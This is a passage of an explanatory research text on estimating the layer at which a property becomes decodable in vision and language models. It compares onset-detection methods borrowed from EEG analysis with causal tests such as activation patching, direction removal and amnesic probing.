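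The 1995 version of the false-discovery-rate method has the shortest typical delay, but almost a third of its onsets are too early. The method limits the share of false alarms among all significant results, so many strong results make the threshold more lenient for the rest. If a property is strongly decodable at 10 of a model's 13 layers, one of the other layers passes if its p-value is below 0.05 × 11/13, or 0.042, which is barely stricter than the uncorrected 0.05. A falsely early onset therefore becomes more likely as more layers carry the property.

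Recording more trials per person shortened the typical delays considerably, but adding people only made the estimate more precise. When Rousselet simulated 20 people and took their median onset, the standard deviation for the cluster sum fell to about 4 ms, but the typical delay was still 34 ms. Similarly, averaging onset layers over many trained copies of a vision model would make the average more precise but no earlier.

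Rousselet points out that equal delays cancel in a comparison between two groups. The delays won't be equal if the curves differ in shape or in strength relative to the noise, and curves for two visual properties usually differ in both.

Rousselet also left out methods that define the onset as the time when a signal reaches a set fraction of its peak, because their estimates are late by definition. This objection applies to accumulation depth only if someone uses that measure to estimate when a property first becomes available.

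### Looking for the change itself

Change-point detection drops the threshold and looks for the place where a curve's behaviour changes. In its simplest form, it splits the curve in two, so that the scores on each side are as close as possible to their own average:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\min_k \left[\sum_{\ell \le k} (M_\ell - \bar{M}_{\le k})^2 + \sum_{\ell > k} (M_\ell - \bar{M}_{> k})^2\right],$$

where $\bar{M}_{\le k}$ and $\bar{M}_{> k}$ are the average scores up to layer $k$ and after it. The change point is then layer $k+1$. Rousselet's version also allowed the spread of the values to change, and looked for two change points, the start and the end of the effect. It had the lowest average error of the six methods. But it assumes that there is an effect to find, and would return an onset even for pure noise. Rousselet suggests using another test first to establish that the effect exists.

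The method isn't a neutral way to order A and B in the invented twelve-layer model, because it treats sudden and gradual rises differently. B's accuracy jumps at layer 5, so the best split comes just before it, after layer 4. A's accuracy rises gradually from layer 2, with no sharp break, so the method splits the rise somewhere in the middle, in this case also after layer 4. The two properties therefore tie with a change point at layer 5, although A comes first by onset and B by peak. A ViT-B/16 also has only 13 places to probe, compared with 251 time points in Rousselet's curves, and 13 are too few to estimate an average and a spread reliably for each of three segments.

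### Why one simulation was late and the other early

The artificial EEG onsets were estimated too late, while the three-layer rule placed the weak protein signal nineteen stages too early. Both simulations had correlated noise, so correlation alone can't explain why the errors went in opposite directions.

Onsets come out late because a signal that rises gradually is weakest at its start. In Rousselet's simulation, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the bump a maximum height of 1. With 50 trials per condition, a single time point passes the 5% threshold when the difference exceeds about

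$$1.98 \times \sqrt{2/50} \approx 0.40.$$

The bump takes about 27 ms to climb that high, which accounts for most of the cluster sum's typical delay of 34 ms. With 150 trials per condition, the required height falls to 0.23 and the bump reaches it in about 16 ms. Rousselet found a delay of 18 ms.

Chance runs of noise before the signal can make the estimated onset too early instead, as they did under the three-layer rule. This happens much less often with a cluster-sum test, because the shuffled data contain equally correlated noise. A run counts only if its total is larger than the longest and strongest chance runs usually reach, which also delays the estimated onset.

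A cluster produced by a real effect can still include noise at its edge. In another of Rousselet's simulations, false positives under the cluster-sum test were more common at the time point next to a real effect than further away. The simulated noise was independent from one time point to the next, and correlated noise could affect more points. Sassenhagen and Draschkow found that over 20% of onsets were too early, while Rousselet found only 0.3%. One reason may be that Sassenhagen and Draschkow used many electrodes, which gave noise more neighbouring points through which to join a cluster, while Rousselet simulated only one.

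Whether an onset is early or late therefore depends on the signal's strength and on the rule used to define the onset, and researchers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed number of layers.

### Simple properties that peak late

Hong, Yamins, Majaj and DiCarlo (2016), in *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*, found that an object's position, size and pose became more readable at higher stages of the visual system and in higher layers of a computer model of vision. Simple properties can therefore peak late, including ones that one might expect the brain to disregard while recognising the object.

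An onset rule would place properties like position early, since lower stages already contain some information about them, while a peak rule would place them late. Neither order shows that position is a complex property. The gap between onset and peak may arise because early stages register where every edge is, but finding an object's position also requires working out which edges belong to it. If so, "position" would mean the locations of edges at the onset and the location of the object at the peak.

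### Where the comparison breaks down

Recordings of the same person looking at the same picture differ from one repeat to the next. A frozen network gives the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so there are no repeats to average. The uncertainty in its accuracy curve comes from which images the researcher sampled and how the probe learned from them. Signal strength can still delay an onset, but more images can reduce that delay almost to nothing, and fatigue doesn't limit how many images a network can process. With enough images, however, even a trace of a property counts as decodable, and many properties will share an onset at the first layer.

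Time also has a physical direction and a physical unit. The layers of a feedforward model run in a fixed order too, but the steps between them have no common unit. A delay of 50 ms is the same length wherever it occurs, whereas the step from layer 3 to layer 4 may involve far more change than the step from layer 10 to layer 11. However, several stages of processing can overlap at one moment in the brain. Cichy, Pantazis and Oliva point out that MEG records signals from the whole brain at once, so early regions may still be active when late ones respond. Some of the later activity may also be feedback from higher regions to lower ones, which a feedforward vision model can't have.

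## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Questions about order are much easier to study in networks than in brains because researchers can change any activation in a network and run the rest of the model again. This lets them test whether later layers use a property that a probe can read. If later layers don't use it, the order of computation can't be inferred from the layer where it becomes readable. For example, colour could become readable at layer 2 and shape at layer 6, but the model could then name the object from its shape alone.

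*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that a successful probe shows that some direction in the activations predicts the property. Many other probes could score as well using different directions, and the model might use one of those directions or none of them. To claim that the model uses the property, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

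### The model's own classifier at every layer

A probe gets fresh weights at each layer, so it can adapt to however that layer encodes a property. The model's final classifier can't adapt, which makes it a stricter readout. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied it to every layer of several vision transformers. The classifier is a matrix $E$ with one row per class, and it normally multiplies only the class token after the last block. Since tokens have the same width throughout, $E$ can multiply any token at any layer. The result is a score for every class, and Vilas and colleagues measured how high the correct class ranked:

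$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{rank of the correct class}}{\text{number of classes}},$$

where the top class has rank 0. They call $r$ identifiability. It is 1 if the correct class comes first and about 0.5 on average for a random ranking.

Identifiability rose with depth in every model, for both patch tokens and the class token. In the last block of ViT-B/32 (which uses 32-pixel patches), the classifier ranked the correct class first for 61% of patch tokens, although it had never been applied to them in training. When the researchers blocked attention between patches, that share fell to 0.1%.

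They also fitted linear probes to ViT-B/32 with ten training images per class. In some inner layers the probes named the class more accurately than the model's own classifier did. But when the researchers removed patches in order of their probe scores, the scores didn't significantly predict which patches mattered to the model's decision. An ordering based on the model's classifier did better. (That ordering used estimates of how much extra attention to a patch would help the class token, so the two orderings differ in more than the readout.)

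*Lab Note*, an informal single-author blog post from January 2026, compares the two readouts on the class token of ViT-B/16. Below the top layer, the fitted probes were substantially more accurate than the final classifier, so the class token contained label information before that information was in a form the final classifier could read. The choice of score also mattered. At layer 5, the correct class ranked first for only about 10% of images, but identifiability was already about 95%, meaning that the correct class ranked about 50th out of 1,000 on average.

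The post also tests whether the model uses this early information. The author took batches of 128 images, shuffled the class tokens among them at one layer, and let the model continue. Almost every image then had its own patches and another image's class token. In the five pretrained models tested, accuracy fell only when the shuffle took place in the last layers, even though probes had found more and more label information in the class token in successive layers before that. The effect was smallest in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Its classifier in this experiment averaged the patch tokens, and shuffling the class tokens hardly changed its accuracy at any layer. Yet a probe on the final class token was more accurate than that classifier.

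The model evidently doesn't need the early information in the class token, but the author's conclusion that the model never uses it is a little too strong. The shuffle leaves the patch tokens intact, so later layers can use them to overwrite a wrong class token, and the model might still draw on a correct one. The source is also one person's lab note, and most of its layer-by-layer accuracies appear only in plots.

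### A count that goes the other way

An earlier study of a different task also found a delay between when a probe can read a property and when the model uses it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a ViT-B/32 to count from one to ten black shapes. They probed its tokens for the count, then used activation patching, copying chosen tokens from one image into the model's processing of another to check whether the answer moved towards the first image's count.

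In the middle layers, probes read the count from the class token with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping that token changed the model's answer only in the final layers. Probes could barely read the overall count from the patches that contained shapes when applied in the middle layers, but swapping those patches there changed the answer. In the final layers, probes read the count from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but swapping them didn't change the answer.

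The swaps suggest that the count moves from the patches to the class token, which the model needs to have right only at the end. The accuracy curves alone would suggest the opposite direction. Huang and Chang describe the account based on the swaps as preliminary. They tested one trained model on 20 pairs of images, and a swapped patch contains more than a count. With three or four shapes, swapping often moved the answer only part of the way.

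The middle-layer patches also show that a probe can miss something the model uses. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports an extreme case in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. The direction with the strongest effect on the model separated two types of task with only 54% accuracy, where chance is 50%, while random directions averaged 82.5%.

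The delay between when a probe can read a property and when the model uses it may differ between properties. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found that at layer 8 of a language model, a probe could read the expertise of the person the model was dealing with, but this began to affect the output only near layer 36. The model had to infer that expertise from the text, and when the text stated the attribute outright, there was no such delay. The paper proposes that the delay grows with the amount of inference required, though it tested this on a small set of texts that the model itself had written. If something similar holds in vision, a model could use two properties in the reverse of the order in which they become readable.

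A model may also never use a property that a probe can read. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studied vision-language models on images that conflict with the models' learned priors. The visual information was readable from the activations whether or not the model's answer matched it.

### Removing a direction

Swapping a whole token can't isolate one property. Direction removal, which Sanghavi applied to depth, deletes only the part of the activations that a probe reads:

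1. Fit a linear probe at the chosen layer and keep its weight vector $w$.
2. Divide $w$ by its length to get a direction of length one, $\hat{w}$.
3. For each activation vector $h$, compute $h \cdot \hat{w}$, which is how far $h$ extends in that direction.
4. Subtract that component and run the remaining layers on the result:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

If $h = (5, 5)$ and $\hat{w} = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $h \cdot \hat{w} = 7$, and subtracting $7\hat{w} = (4.2, 5.6)$ from $h$ leaves $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$. The probe's weighted sum is now $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$. To remove several directions at once, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses $h' = h - \alpha\,UU^\top h$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular vectors of length one. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the directions completely, and a smaller value removes them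 partially.

Removing one direction rarely removes the property. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why with an activation of two numbers. Suppose the activation contains a yes-or-no answer $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read $y$ from the second number. The model fails if its next layer reads the first number and is unaffected if that layer reads the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs $y$, because the activation still contains $y$.

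Jiang checked this in small transformers and other sequence models trained on tasks such as tracking whether the number of ones so far in a string is odd or even. After Jiang removed one direction, a refitted probe scored within 0.02 of its original score in 58 of 60 runs.

The remedy is to repeat the removal with iterative nullspace projection, which fits a probe, removes its direction, and fits another probe to what is left until no linear probe beats chance. On the odd-or-even task and a task about combining permutations, removing a single direction had lowered the accuracy of Jiang's models by at most 4.9%, which made the property look unimportant. Repeated removal eliminated 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by less than 4%.

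Jiang's results also count against treating the layer with the highest probe accuracy as the most important one. In Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model retrained to track how deeply brackets are nested, probe accuracy was highest at the last layer. But the largest drop in performance came from removing the probe's direction four layers earlier. That drop was 30 points, compared with 0.4 for removing a random direction, though it varied a lot between runs. Removing a single direction also measures only how fragile a layer is. Still, the layer with the highest probe accuracy was not the most fragile one in any pretrained model for which Jiang compared the two.

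### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used repeated removal to find out which properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed a property from the activations after the last block, then compared BERT's accuracy with its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%. The table covers four of their six properties, with the word to be predicted visible in the sentence.

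| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Types of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Where phrases start | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could find the starts of phrases quite well, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT might have used the information in an earlier layer. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt performance, although six is a small sample.

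They next removed a property at one layer and trained new probes for it at every later layer. With the word visible, removing parts of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points. Later layers could apparently recover the part of speech, perhaps from remaining information about the word itself. Removal from the upper layers lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. With the word hidden, as in BERT's training, early removal had a more lasting effect. After removal at the second layer, later probes scored between 33% and 42%, not far above the 32% they would get by always choosing the most common part of speech.

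Elazar and colleagues used the same removals to compare where the model uses a property with where a probe can read it. When the word was visible, probes could read its part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing that information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12. When the word was hidden, removal did great damage around layer 3, although probes could read the property accurately only towards the end. Choosing the layer where probe accuracy first rises would have given too early an answer in the first case, and choosing the layer where it peaks would have given too late an answer in the second.

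### Removing A, then removing B

Elazar and colleagues removed and probed for the same property. To test whether a model computes B from A, researchers can instead remove A and look for damage to B. They remove A from every token at one layer, let the later layers run, and fit a new probe for B at some later layer $\ell$. They then do the same with equally many random directions. The effect of A on B is

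$$E_{A \to B} = M_{B,\ell}^{\text{random removed}} - M_{B,\ell}^{A\text{ removed}},$$

where $M_{B,\ell}$ is the score of B's probe. Exchanging the two properties gives $E_{B \to A}$. Nobody seems to have published this two-way test for a pair of visual properties, but its possible results are easy to set out.

| Removing A harms B | Removing B harms A | What it supports | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
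| Yes | No | The model computes B from A | Removing A also deleted something else that B needs |
| No | Yes | The model computes A from B | Removing B also deleted something else that A needs |
| No | No | The model computes A and B in parallel | Later layers rebuilt what was missing or used a nonlinear trace of it |
| Yes | Yes | Each property helps the model to refine the other | A and B share directions in the activations |

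Suppose that in the invented twelve-layer model, removing A at layer 4 lowers B's accuracy at layer 8 to 70%, while removing random directions leaves it at 96%. Removing B has no effect on A. This would support the order given by the onset rule, which puts A first, even though B reaches its peak earlier. If instead removing B harmed A but removing A did not harm B, B would be the better candidate for the earlier step, despite A's earlier onset. This is possible because A's accuracy keeps improving after B's has jumped, and that late improvement could depend on B. A vision model might likewise use rough edges to estimate depth, then use depth to decide which edges are the outlines of objects. Removing edges at an early layer would then affect depth, and removing depth at a later layer would affect edges.

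If neither removal has an effect, neither the onset order nor the peak order is likely to be an order of computation. If both removals do harm, researchers have to rule out overlap before concluding that the properties refine each other. They can test for overlap by refitting B's probe at the layer where they removed A. No later layer has run at that point, so any drop in accuracy there reflects shared directions rather than computation.

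The choice of layer alone can create an asymmetry between the effects of removing A and removing B. At layer 2 of the invented model, A is readable but B is at chance, so there is no linear trace of B to remove. At layer 8, B is easy to remove, but most of A is already in the residual stream, which will carry it forward whether or not the model used B to compute it. Removing B would therefore appear harmless to A at either layer. A fairer test removes each property in turn at a single layer where both are readable and probe accuracy for both is still rising. At layer 5, A's accuracy has 9 points left to gain and B's has 21. If removing A there stops B's accuracy from improving, B's remaining gain depended on A. The test can't show how B made its earlier gains, because they came before the removal.

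To run this test on Sanghavi's properties, researchers would need photographs labelled for both boundaries and depth. Otherwise they couldn't confirm that they had removed boundary information for the same images on which they measured the damage to depth.

### When a removal misleads

Removing a property can do a lot of unrelated damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments. Iterative projection deleted 779 directions to remove grammatical relations, which cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%. Deleting 779 random directions cut it further, to 4.7%, so the drop was not evidence that BERT used grammatical relations. Random removal also reduced accuracy more than targeted removal for detailed parts of speech, but not for coarse ones.

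They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection uses one direction per class, running from the average activation of all other classes to the average activation of that class. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. Both needed to remove only 41 directions for grammatical relations.

| Grammatical relations removed by | Word prediction | Same number of random directions |
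|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 93.7% |

BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but most of the original drop of more than 80 points came from losing other useful information. The researchers also gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output stage. Accuracy recovered to about 97% after either precise method but only to 87% after iterative projection, which had evidently deleted other useful information. In the two-way test, researchers could give A's labels back and see whether B recovers.

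Deleting a random direction removes little if the activations hardly vary along it, which makes it a weak comparison. Jiang therefore also deleted random directions with about as much variance as the probe's direction. This lowered the models' performance by at most 0.4%, so the damage from deleting the probe's direction didn't come from its variance alone.

Neither kind of random control accounts for properties that are correlated in photographs. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, probed for whether two patches belong to the same object. In the large version of DINOv2, their best probe was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". They report that removing this signal made the model perform worse. But *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) found that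 the signal weakens as two patches of an object get further apart, and that part of it tracks the object's class. Removing the signal may therefore also remove information about nearness or class, and the later paper says a causal account is still missing. In the two-way test, images in which A and B vary independently would reduce this risk, as they did in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments.

A linear removal can also leave the property in a form that a linear probe can't read. Li and colleagues' best probe multiplied the two patches' activations together, and from the middle layers on it clearly outperformed one that only added them. In one of Jiang's runs, a refitted probe scored 51.4% after 23 removals (chance was 50%), yet the model still solved its task and may have used a nonlinear trace to do so. This objection weakens a null result much more than a positive one. If removing A harms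 B far more than the controls do, a surviving trace of A can't explain the harm.

Later layers may rebuild a property, as they did in BERT, or find it in another part of the image. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied this in image classifiers that rely on misleading cues, such as the land or water behind a bird. They ran each image with and without the cue. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the run without it, and measured

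$$W_\ell = \frac{z - z_\ell^{\text{swapped}}}{z - z^{\text{no cue}}},$$

where $z$ is the model's score for the class it originally chose. A value of 1 means that the swap undoes the cue's whole effect, and 0 means that it undoes none of it. Wang and Lu report that the cue's trace first spreads beyond its original location while the swap still works. In later layers the swap stops working, although the cue still affects the answer.

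For the two-way test, researchers should remove A from all tokens, not just the patches where it appears in the image, and then refit A's probe at the following layers. If the probe can read A again, they can repeat the removal at each layer up to the one where they measure B, with matching random removals as a control. Finding B intact is evidence of parallel computation only if A stays removed.

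The last objection is that a removal and the measurement of its effect can rely on the same probe. Refitting the probe avoids the simplest version of this problem, but a refitted probe may adapt to a change that the model's later layers can't handle. The model's output is therefore a better measure when it includes B. If a model outputs a depth map, researchers can remove edges and check the map directly. They would still need a depth probe for an image classifier, because worse object recognition would show that the model needs edges, but not that it computes depth from them.

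An unchanged output doesn't prove that the model never uses a property, either. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed the features behind a toxicity probe's score in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. The score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the model's next word stayed the same for every prompt. When they instead removed the features behind the next word, the word always changed and the score barely moved. But the experiment checked only the next word, and the model might have used the toxicity information later in the text.
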